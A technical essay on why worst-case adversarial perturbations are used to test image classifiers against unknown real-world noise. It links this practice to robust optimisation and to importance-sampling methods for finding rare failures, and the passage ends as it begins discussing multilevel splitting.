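# Worst-case perturbations as a stand-in for unknown real-world noise in testing classifiers

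## Why classifiers are tested against an adversary who may not exist

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, and test it by counting its mistakes on other pictures from the same source. That count predicts performance in use only if the pictures in use resemble the test pictures, and they generally don't. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, begins its case with this limitation.

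Over years of service, a classifier that reads road signs through a car's camera will face rain on the lens, a sensor that grows noisier as it warms up, a mount that works loose and shakes, and low sun that washes out half the frame. An engineer can list some of these effects, but nobody can list them all or say how often and how strongly each will occur. Testing on random noise therefore requires guessing its distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Gaussian and uniform distributions common in this literature are only illustrative, and that evidence for the right distribution in a given application is often impossible to get.

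The tester can instead set a limit on how large a change may be and search for the most damaging change within it, without guessing how often each kind of noise occurs. The method comes from computer security, where there is a real attacker, but many people use it where they expect none. Yan (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, says the worst-case perturbation within a limited budget serves to examine a model's sensitivity to any type of input noise. Coding theory took the same approach much earlier. Biggio (2021), in *ML Security*, contrasts Shannon's model of a noisy channel, which corrupts a message at random with known probabilities, with Hamming's, in which the channel may corrupt the message in any way up to a fixed number of errors.

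### Terms and formulas

A *perturbation* is a change to an input that leaves its correct label the same, such as speckle on a photograph of a stop sign. The *perturbation set* contains the changes a test allows. It is usually a *norm ball*, which limits the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, in any combination. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of pixel changes, so an ℓ2 ball allows a big change to a few pixels or a slight change to many. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that small balls are popular because a small enough change should not alter the true class, so if the classifier's answer flips, the classifier is wrong.

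The *error set* contains all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An *attack* is an algorithm that searches the perturbation set for a change that moves an input into the error set. The strongest attacks use gradients. They compute how the classifier's loss (a number that grows as its answer gets worse) responds to a tiny change in each pixel, change the pixels in a direction that raises the loss, and repeat. *Adversarial training* runs an attack at each training step to find the most damaging perturbation it can, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. According to lecture slides from MIT, ordinary training minimises the expected loss, while adversarial training minimises the expected value of the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations.

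Two quantities matter for everything that follows. Write *f* for the classifier, (*x*, *y*) for an image and its correct label, and *S* for the perturbation set. *Worst-case robustness*, also called adversarial robustness, is the share of images for which no change in *S* causes an error:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S \,\big]$$

The other quantity needs a *noise distribution* *Q*, meaning the probabilities with which perturbations occur when the system is in use. The *failure probability* at an image is the chance that a perturbation drawn from *Q* causes an error:

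$$p_Q(x,y) = \Pr_{\delta \sim Q}\big[\, f(x+\delta) \neq y \,\big]$$

*Probabilistic robustness* is one minus the failure probability, usually averaged over test images. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets it as a long-run frequency, the share of perturbations that would leave the label unchanged if one kept drawing them independently forever. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) instead treats it as a yes-or-no property, which holds at an image if the failure probability under uniform noise is at most a chosen tolerance. Here, the term means the averaged version.

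### The inequality behind the practice

Suppose every perturbation that ever occurs lies in *S*. Fix one image. Either no perturbation in *S* causes an error, in which case noise can't cause one either and the failure probability is zero, or at least one perturbation does, in which case the worst-case test counts the image as a failure, and a failure probability can't exceed one anyway. Either way the worst-case verdict (0 for safe, 1 for failed) is at least as large as the failure probability. Averaging over images gives

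$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,p_Q(x,y)\,\big] \;\le\; 1 - R_{\text{worst}}$$

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of *Q*. A classifier with worst-case robustness of 90% will fail on at most 10% of images on average, whether the noise is Gaussian, uniform or from any other distribution on the set. Bounds that hold for every distribution on a set have a long history in robust optimisation. Wang and colleagues prove the inequality for classifiers and add that it can't be tightened without knowing more about the noise. If *Q* can be any distribution, it can be one that always delivers the worst perturbation for each image, and the two sides are then equal.

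Real noise is seldom the worst case, so the bound can be very loose. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Of the images the network initially classified correctly, it still classified 97.21% correctly on average under uniform random noise, but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The inequality holds there, but it only limits the failure rate under noise to at most 100%.

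The bound also has two conditions that are easy to break. One is that the noise must fall inside *S*. If it falls outside with probability η, the guarantee weakens to a failure rate of at most 1 − *R*<sub>worst</sub> + η, which is useless once most of the noise lies outside. Sun glare can shift pixels by far more than 8 steps of brightness. So can a jolt that moves the picture sideways by a pixel or two, since a pixel at the edge of a sign changes from red to the color of the sky. A better set is hard to define. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) defend adversarial robustness as a proxy for robustness to some common corruptions in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, but concede that for most such corruptions nobody has a proper mathematical description of the plausible changes. Carlini and colleagues say that a test of worst-case performance under randomness must make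 assumptions that capture the space of perturbations, and they list failing to do so among the severe flaws that can void an evaluation.

The other condition is that the tester knows the worst case exactly. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws are enough to estimate an average, but finding the maximum over a ball in thousands of dimensions is usually intractable. Testers therefore run attacks and report *accuracy under attack*, the share of images still classified correctly after the attacks tried. This figure can only overstate worst-case robustness, because a better attack might succeed where those attacks failed. Accuracy under random noise, which testers can also measure, is likewise at least as high as worst-case robustness. Either of the two measured accuracies could be the higher one, so 60% accuracy under attack does not guarantee 60% under noise.

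When Carlini and colleagues wrote in the late 2010s, other researchers were quickly breaking most published defences, often because of gradient masking: the defence scrambled the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks failed but the errors remained. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a score against a fixed attack matters only to the extent that the attack can be expected to find the errors that exist. It also presents attacks that dramatically cut the accuracy of defences suspected of merely hiding their errors. Carlini and colleagues recommend a check for special cases: try 10,000 or more random perturbations of the permitted size on each image. A worst-case attack should find errors at least as often as random noise does, so if the noise finds them more often, the attack is broken.

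A mathematical proof that no error exists in the ball would properly satisfy the condition, since a proven lower bound on worst-case robustness is also a lower bound on accuracy under any noise in the ball. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs for that reason. They also note that proofs are often computationally infeasible for networks of even modest size, and that they cover only the specific images checked, not new ones.

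### Three reasons for attacking a classifier

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for adversarial evaluation, and only one involves an attacker.

One reason is security, since spammers want spam to pass a filter and malware writers want their programs to look benign. This reason is strong where someone profits from the error and weak elsewhere. The same paper concedes that attackers may have little financial motive to fool a self-driving car. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) goes further and argues that many such threats do not justify the drawbacks of a robust model, either because an attack is unlikely or because a safeguard outside the model works better. Security alone is therefore a weak reason to test the road-sign camera this way.

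Another reason is to measure progress towards human-level ability. Classifiers match people on many benchmarks, yet changes that people barely notice can reduce the same classifiers' accuracy to that of random guessing, which suggests that the two reach their decisions differently. But people may not be robust either. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that people under time pressure also misclassify some adversarial images, and *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) contends that human judgement is not adversarially robust at all, and that safety requires robustness only to the shifts one expects in deployment. That last point would be decisive if one could list those shifts, but the problem arose because the road-sign engineer can't.

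The remaining reason is the one that carries the practice where no attacker exists. Real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict, and random testing is poor at exposing rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails one time in a billion with a system that never fails. Run a million independent random trials on the faulty one. Each trial passes with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

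$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. More than 999 times in 1,000 the tester goes home with a clean record for both systems.

If *n* trials produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical statisticians know this rule well. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, credits the formula to Hanley and restricts it to more than 30 cases. By this rule, a million trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the rate in the example. Lowering the bound to one in a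 billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

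An attack searches for errors instead of waiting for a random draw to hit one, so it may find a rare error as easily as a common one. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to cause a failure and can't, that is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will cause one. This holds only if the randomness stays within the perturbation set and the attack is good enough to find the errors there, so their claim about "any" unforeseen randomness is too broad. An attack also doesn't measure how often noise would cause an error. An image that would be misclassified under noise once in a billion tries counts as a failure, just like one that would be misclassified half the time.

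### An asymmetric claim about norm balls

Real threats are not confined to an ℓp norm ball, and Carlini and colleagues call the restriction highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that a classifier that lacks robustness within the ball almost certainly lacks robustness to more realistic threats too, although robustness within the ball does not imply robustness to those threats. A buyer could then use the test to rule out classifiers, but would learn little from a pass.

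The claim by Carlini and colleagues is close to a truism for attackers, since a realistic attacker who can make every perturbation in the ball, and others besides, can use any error in it. Random noise hits an error only by chance, and if errors fill a tiny fraction of the ball, it may practically never do so. The claim concerns threat models, and extending it to rain and sensor noise requires a further premise that Carlini and colleagues did not argue for. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) holds that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to natural disturbances.

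### What to ask of each case

The cases that follow range from engineering design to photographs and text, and three questions apply to all of them.

A classifier's worst-case error over a set of perturbations is guaranteed to bound its error under real noise only if the set covers that noise. Otherwise, any benefit of worst-case testing has to be shown by experiment.

The worst-case test may not rank models as real noise would. An engineer choosing between two classifiers needs that ranking more than the bound, and the inequality does not determine it. A model with worst-case robustness of 50% may fail under noise on 5% of images while a model with 40% fails on 1%. The CIFAR-10 results of Wang and colleagues are an extreme case. Four networks scored between 0.00% and 0.01% under AutoAttack, too close to rank, but from 93.36% to 97.21% under uniform noise. Gaussian and Laplace noise put them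 in the same order as uniform noise.

Testing a classifier on randomly sampled noise takes very little skill and no access to the model's internals. A serious worst-case attack requires both skill and access, because the tester has to adapt it to each model. If the result persuades the engineer to switch to a robust model, that model may be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are improbable and errors do little harm. The choice between the two tests depends on how rare failures must be to be tolerable. About 300 random trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, provided that they sample the right noise.

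## Robust optimisation: replacing an unknown distribution with a set

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general rule, called the *minimax* rule, for choosing between procedures when nobody knows which conditions will hold. The rule is to choose the procedure whose worst expected loss across all the possible conditions is smallest.

Suppose the road-sign engineer can buy either of two cameras. With camera A the classifier misreads 1% of signs in dry weather and 20% in rain, and with camera B it misreads 5% in both. Minimax selects B because its worst error rate is lower, so the engineer doesn't need to know how often it rains. But if it rains 5% of the time, A misreads only 1.95% of signs on average, and A has the lower average unless it rains more than about 21% of the time. Wald treated such problems as games against Nature. He conceded that Nature can hardly want to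 harm the statistician, but thought it reasonable to act as if it did, because its choice is unknown. People who test a classifier with worst-case perturbations when they expect no attacker reason in the same way.

### Designs that must hold for every value in a set

Engineers took up the idea through linear programming, which minimises a cost subject to inequalities such as "the supports must carry at least this load". The coefficients come from measurements and forecasts, so they are inexact. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced exact coefficients with convex sets and accepted only solutions that satisfy the constraints for every value in the sets. Each decision variable has its own column of coefficients, and he gave each column a separate set. Because the columns vary separately, every coefficient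 in a constraint can take its worst value at once. The solution is therefore as cautious as if each coefficient could vary freely within an interval. Together, such intervals form a box, the same shape as an ℓ∞ ball.

Very little work followed for two decades, until Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, described Soyster's version as the most conservative one and developed the theory for ellipsoids, which exclude the corners where every uncertain parameter takes its worst value at once. An "uncertainty set" in this field is what writers on classifiers call a "perturbation set".

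Small errors in the data can badly damage a design that ignores them. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) examine one constraint of PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables from a standard test collection. Its coefficients, such as −15.79081, probably describe some technical process and are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. In the worst case, errors of up to 0.1% in these coefficients make the supposedly optimal solution miss the requirement by 450% of the required value. Random errors are nearly as bad. With independent, uniformly distributed errors of the same size, the solution violated the constraint in half of 1,000 draws, and by more than 150% in 18% of all draws. Protecting the solutions against such errors made the objective less than 1% worse in every problem in the collection.

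Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a cantilever arm made of thin bars. They measured its compliance, the energy it stores under load, which is lower for a stiffer structure. The arm that was optimal for the intended load had a compliance of 1 under that load, but more than 3,360 under another load a tenth as large. They redesigned the arm to withstand an ellipsoid of loads. The new arm had a compliance of 1.0024 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under any of the small loads. The redesign barely raised compliance under the intended load because many designs were almost equally good for that load, and the robust method could select a stable one. There may not be a similar range of almost equally good image classifiers to select from.

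### Why a bound seemed safer than a guessed distribution

Ben-Tal and colleagues give several reasons for preferring a set, and some apply to classifiers better than others.

The most relevant reason to replace a distribution with a set is that the distribution is unknown. Even when the data are random, estimating a general distribution in many dimensions takes an enormous number of observations. Designers who use a distribution anyway therefore rely on oversimplified guesses, and they can hardly tell how badly a wrong guess will affect their designs. It is much easier to say how far a quantity can stray than how often it will stray by each amount.

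A set also makes it simple to add a safety margin. A civil engineer who has calculated the thickness of a bar multiplies it by 1.2 or 1.5 to allow for flawed material and an imperfect model. Enlarging the set is the equivalent step. A distribution can't be enlarged in this way because its probabilities must add up to one, so giving more weight to one danger takes weight away from another.

Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that people who play a lottery every week can rely on long-run frequencies, but a person has only one pension, so a 99% guarantee means less. This argument is less relevant to the camera, because a road-sign classifier reads thousands of signs and its failure rate is a long-run frequency. They also name communications, weather forecasting and mass production as fields where probabilities work well and worst-case decisions can be too cautious to be practical.

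In linear programming, the worst case over a reasonable convex set is easy to compute, while the exact probability of violating a constraint is hard to compute even for independent uniform noise. This is a computational argument for replacing the distribution with a set. For neural networks, the worst case is harder to compute than the probability, so the same argument favours keeping the distribution.

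A result from control engineering shows what can go wrong with an assumed distribution. *Linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control computes the controller with the lowest average cost when the disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian with stated intensities. A filter estimates the state of the machine from noisy readings, and a regulator acts on the estimate. Regulators that act on the true state have a guaranteed stability margin, meaning that the machine's response can differ from the model by a known amount before the system becomes unstable. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG design, with its filter, has no guaranteed margin.

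Doyle proved it with an example that has only two state variables. By his formulas, when the weight on performance and the intensity of the disturbance both equal 1, an actuator 6% stronger than the designer assumed makes the system unstable. When both equal 10,000, 0.01% stronger is enough. The controller is always optimal for the Gaussian noise in the model, but the noise model leaves out the constant error in actuator strength that causes the instability. This is a good reason to distrust optimality under assumed noise, but it doesn't show that a worst-case search is better than random testing, since a tester who tried a few random actuator strengths within 10% of the assumed one would also have found the fault.

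### What independence buys

A designer who knows a little about the noise can often choose a better set than a box. The mathematics is clearest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, adds the results to get a score, and decides by whether the score is above a threshold. Noise δ<sub>i</sub> on each input shifts the score by *S* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>. Assume that each δ<sub>i</sub> is at most ε in size, averages zero and is independent of the others. The distributions can otherwise have any shape and differ from input to input.

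For any positive number λ, applying Markov's inequality to e<sup>λS</sup> gives

$$\Pr[S > t] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda t}\,\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda w_i \delta_i}\big]$$

where independence lets us write the expectation as a product. An exponential curve is convex, so between −ε and ε it lies below the straight line that joins its two end values. Because the noise averages zero, each expectation is at most the midpoint of that line, cosh(λ*w*<sub>i</sub>ε), which in turn is at most exp(λ²*w*<sub>i</sub>²ε²/2). Multiplying these together and choosing λ = *t*/(ε²‖*w*‖₂²), which makes the bound as small as possible, gives

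$$\Pr[S > t] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\,\varepsilon^2\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\right)$$

This is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, which Ben-Tal and colleagues use to turn a statement about probabilities into one about sets. If *t* = Ωε‖*w*‖₂, where Ω is a safety factor that the designer chooses, the probability is at most exp(−Ω²/2). This is below one in a million for Ω = 5.26 and below one in a trillion for Ω = 7.44. The same *t* is the largest shift that any perturbation of Euclidean length Ωε can cause. A classifier that withstands every perturbation in a ball of that radius will therefore fail under independent noise of any shape with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). If the limit on the noise differs between inputs, the ball becomes an ellipsoid.

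A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs. If each has a weight of 1, an ℓ∞ attack can shift the score by 3,072ε by pushing every input the same way. The Euclidean length of the weights is √3,072, or about 55.4, so for a probability of one in a million the formula gives 5.26 × 55.4ε, or about 291ε. Independent noise exceeds that shift with a probability of at most one in a million, whatever the shape of its distribution. The attack's shift is more than ten times as large.

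An image whose score is 500ε above the threshold easily fails the worst-case test, because an attack can lower the score by six times that amount. The test correctly shows that failure is possible, but under independent noise its probability is at most exp(−500²/6,144), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so nobody would ever observe it.

Suppose the noise moves each input by exactly +ε or −ε, independently and with equal probability. Every possible draw then has Euclidean length 55.4ε, far outside the ball of radius 5.26ε. The set that protects the classifier therefore contains none of the perturbations that can occur, as Ben-Tal and colleagues point out for sets of this type. Covering the noise is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. A small set can protect against large noise if the noise is independent across inputs and averages zero, and the score is a plain sum. A neural network's score isn't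 a plain sum, so the guarantee does not automatically transfer to it.

### One change of brightness

Suppose instead that a cloud covers the sun and every input falls by ε. The score then shifts by the full 3,072ε, so the attack's result, which was very pessimistic for independent noise, is exactly right here. The image whose score is 500ε above the threshold fails once every input falls by 0.163ε. At the common limit of ε = 8/255, that is 1.3 of the camera's 255 brightness steps.

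An engineer who measured each pixel separately would not learn how likely a large shift is, because that also depends on how the noise is correlated between pixels. Suppose the noise at each input is uniform between −ε and ε. The shift exceeds 291ε at most once in a million draws if the inputs vary independently, but about 45% of the time if they all rise and fall together. In an intermediate case, the noise is constant over each 8-by-8 patch of each colour channel but independent between patches. It then has 48 independent parts instead of 3,072, and the one-in-a-million bound rises to about 2,331ε, three-quarters of the worst case.

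In the PILOT4 constraint, random errors did damage of the same order as the worst case because independent errors couldn't average out much. Only seven of the uncertain coefficients multiply a nonzero variable, and one of those seven terms accounts for about half of the total. With thousands of inputs of similar weight, independent errors cancel almost completely.

Equal weights make brightness look unusually dangerous. If half the weights were −1, a uniform change in brightness would not shift the score, but the attack would still shift it by 3,072ε. To match the attack, natural noise would have to darken the inputs with positive weights and brighten the others. How realistic that is depends on the classifier as well as on natural conditions. It is easy to imagine if the positive weights all lie in the left half of the picture, where a shadow might fall, but hard to imagine if the signs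 alternate like the squares of a chessboard.

The linear case also shows how the worst-case test can rank classifiers wrongly. Suppose one classifier adds up all 3,072 inputs and has a score 2,000ε above its threshold, while another adds up just ten inputs and has a score 9ε above its own. An attack must move each input by 0.65ε to defeat the first and by 0.9ε to defeat the second, so the second looks more robust. But under coin-toss noise of size ε, the second fails whenever the noise lowers all ten inputs, which happens once in 1,024 draws on average, while the first practically never fails. If the noise is a change of brightness, the attack's ranking is correct.

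### Sets of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* puts the set around the distribution of the data instead of around each input. The designer takes the observed distribution *P*₀, collects all distributions close to it, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. Which distributions count as close depends on how distance is measured. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) explain in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that one family of measures, the *f*-divergences, works best when the possible inputs stay the same and only their frequencies change. A set defined this way can include distributions with more night-time photographs than the sample, but not ones with grainier photographs.

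Sinha and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving examples, given a cost *c*(*z*, *z*₀) for changing example *z*₀ into *z*. Writing ℓ for the loss, θ for the classifier's parameters and ρ for the permitted distance, they use the following identity:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,Z)\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

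The left side is a search over distributions. The right side is an attack on one example at a time, which maximises the loss minus a penalty of γ per unit of movement. Training against that attack is a form of adversarial training. The usual form replaces the penalty with a hard limit, which allows any change up to ε and forbids anything larger. Under that limit, the worst distribution moves every example to the most damaging point in its own ε-ball, and the distributional problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. The title of Staib and Jegelka's paper, *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, states this relationship.

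A standard attack has the same limit for each input (Bai, 2023, *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*), whereas a distributional limit applies to the average over the data. If the average squared distance may not exceed ε², the attacker can leave 99 images in 100 unchanged and move the remaining one by 10ε. A distributional limit may therefore suit a camera that works well on most days and very badly on a few.

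Sinha and colleagues also made progress on computing the worst case. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate, a large enough penalty γ on perturbations makes the attacker's objective concave, with a single peak. Gradient ascent can then find the true maximum to any desired accuracy, and they can compute an upper limit on the worst-case loss for the whole population. Their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. Because the penalty has to be large, the guarantee covers only what they call small to moderate robustness. It also excludes networks built from ReLUs, a very common component with a kink in its response, and finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard.

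Moving from inputs to distributions helps less with sensor noise than one might hope, because the worst distribution in the set is still one that an attacker who knows the weights would choose. In the 3,072-input example, independent uniform noise moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 32ε. If the photographs are far apart to begin with, a Wasserstein set with squared cost that is large enough to include this noise also includes a distribution in which every image moves 32ε straight towards the threshold. That shifts the score by about 1,774ε, while the noise typically shifts it by 32ε.

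Worst-case reasoning may help even when there is no attacker or noise. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε on a linear classifier lowers the score of a correctly classified example by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training the classifier to resist the attack discourages large weights. Statisticians have long penalised large weights, a practice called *regularisation*, because it reduces errors on new data. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) describes robust optimisation as a new explanation of why regularisation works. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, found a similar link between robust optimisation and regularisation using another measure of distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy.

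### Over-conservatism and smaller sets

The standard complaint about all these methods is that they are too cautious. Ben-Tal and colleagues illustrate it with an investor who can choose among 199 risky assets, whose returns are independent and lie within known ranges, and a bank account that pays 5%. If every return may take its worst value at once, the robust solution is to leave all the money in the bank. If the designer intersects the box of possible returns with a ball and accepts a 0.5% risk of falling short, the guaranteed profit rises to 12%. In a simulation with a million draws, the actual risk was a tenth of the permitted risk. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore shrank the ball until the simulated risk was 0.47%, which raised the profit to 14.7%.

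The usual reply to the complaint is to choose a smaller set, which is reasonable as long as the returns are independent. In September 2008, Lehman Brothers failed and share prices fell together all over the world. A portfolio that relies on 199 assets being independent is exposed to a general crash in the same way that the linear classifier is exposed to a cloud.

A designer who knows which kinds of noise to expect can build the set from those kinds. Suppose the camera's noise consists of independent errors of up to ε on each input plus a common change of brightness of up to ε/10. At the one-in-a-million level, the independent errors contribute 291ε and the brightness change at most 307ε. Together they contribute at most 598ε, about a fifth of what an ℓ∞ attack of size ε achieves. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* defines a test of this mixed type for classifiers in general. It gives each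 image a family of noise distributions instead of a set of points, and takes the highest loss under any distribution in the family. The tester doesn't have to guess the exact distribution but still has to decide which family it belongs to.

For designers who are unsure where the set should end, Ben-Tal and colleagues also suggest requiring the design to hold everywhere inside the set and limiting how fast performance may deteriorate with distance outside it. The choice of boundary then matters less, because noise slightly beyond it can reduce performance only slightly. An ordinary test of accuracy under attack sets no such limit, so a classifier can pass at 8/255 and fail completely at 9/255.

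Using a smaller set requires a reason to exclude some perturbations. For the linear classifier, the reason was the assumption of independent noise, which cut the necessary protection by a factor of ten. The road-sign engineer can defend that assumption for a sensor's electronic noise, because each pixel has its own circuit. But rain, glare and a loose mount affect many pixels at once, so the engineer can't use independence to justify a smaller box for them, and can't be sure the original box was large enough.

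## Failures too rare for random testing

Carlini and colleagues argued from arithmetic that a search can expose failures that random trials would almost never hit. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports a DeepMind experiment on programs that had learned to drive a car and to keep a body upright in a simulator.

### Learning from weaker agents where to look

The programs were *reinforcement learning agents*, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The driving agent raced around tracks with randomly generated shapes and failed if it hit a wall. The humanoid agent controlled a jointed body that began each run, or *episode*, in a random standing pose. It failed if the body's head dropped below 70 centimetres.

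After almost 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. A tester who watched 50,000 random episodes would have had about a 63% chance of seeing no falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need to watch about 330,000 episodes, more than it took to train the agent.

Uesato and colleagues wanted to run the agent only where it was likely to fail, so they trained a small neural network to predict the probability of failure from the track or the pose. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so the network learned from records of earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often during training. The network also took the stage of training as an input.

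Such a predictor can badly misjudge how often the finished agent fails and still be useful. If it overstates the danger of every track tenfold, the order of the tracks stays the same. But it is only useful if the tracks that defeated the weak agents are also the most dangerous ones for the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues concede that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent fails in entirely different ways than the weak ones.

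Each search for a failure drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the usual generator, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Discarding the others wasted little time, because a prediction is much faster than a simulation. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. An estimate of the failure rate counts as good enough if it has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

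| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the median humanoid agent, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which reran the starting poses that had led to falls during training, needed about 10,000 episodes. It found no falls for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others.

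Unlike an attack on pixels, the guided search takes all its starting conditions from the generator, so any failure the search finds could also arise by chance in random testing. A pixel attack can return a perturbation that no rain or sensor would produce. Nobody showed that the generator's tracks resemble real roads, however, so their realism is still an assumption.

### Turning a search into a failure rate

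A crash after five episodes doesn't mean that the agent crashes once in five races, because the tester picked the worst tracks on purpose. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. The tester draws conditions from a distribution *Q* that favours dangerous ones, and gives each failure a weight equal to how often the condition occurs in reality divided by how often the tester draws it. If *P* is the real distribution and *c*(*x*) is 1 for a failure under condition *x* and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

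$$p \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[c(x)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,c(x)\right]$$

The weighted average over the tester's draws is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the true failure probability. This holds for any *Q* that can produce every condition under which failures occur.

Suppose the road-sign classifier fails only in low sun, which affects one picture in 1,000. If it misreads one in 1,000 of those low-sun pictures, its overall failure rate is one in a million. Ten thousand random pictures would include about ten in low sun and almost certainly no failure. If the tester instead takes half of the 10,000 pictures in low sun, the classifier will misread about five of them. Low sun is then 500 times as common in the test as on the road, so the tester counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. Five failures add up to 0.01, and dividing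 by 10,000 pictures gives one in a million.

The calculation requires knowing *P*. If low sun actually affects one picture in 100, each failure counts as 1/50, and the same five failures imply a rate of one in 100,000. More testing of the classifier cannot show which figure is right, because the two differ only in how often they assume the sun is low. Importance sampling thus removes the need for millions of trials, but testers still have to know *P*, which is the difficulty that led them to use the worst case.

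The choice of *Q* also matters. Suppose the classifier fails in fog too, but the tester almost never draws fog. Most tests will miss those failures and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional test will hit one and give it a very large weight. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen if their predictor underrates the risk of failure in some conditions. They expect it to overrate the risk in most conditions, because it learned from weaker agents, and they suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

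For estimating the failure rate with a perfect predictor, the best sampling distribution *Q* draws each condition in proportion to its real frequency times the square root of its failure probability. A track that is 100 times as likely to cause a crash as another equally common track should therefore come up ten times as often. Drawing only the worst tracks would be ideal for finding a crash, but would give little information about the many milder tracks that also contribute to the rate. This is why the predictor saved much less work in estimating the rate than in finding a failure. On the humanoid task, it reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 34 for the rate and about 3,100 for the search.

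Better estimates also help to rank systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so a tester would have had to choose among them at random. Using importance sampling, the researchers quickly identified the weak versions and selected one more than three times as reliable as the random choice. Reliability did not improve steadily with training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor alternative.

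### Approaching a rare error in stages

Uesato and colleagues could observe only whether an agent failed. A classifier's scores also show how close it came to an error. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used these scores to estimate failure probabilities far too small for random sampling. Their method, *multilevel splitting*, dates back to Kahn and Harris in 1951. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that it was later applied to driving programs.

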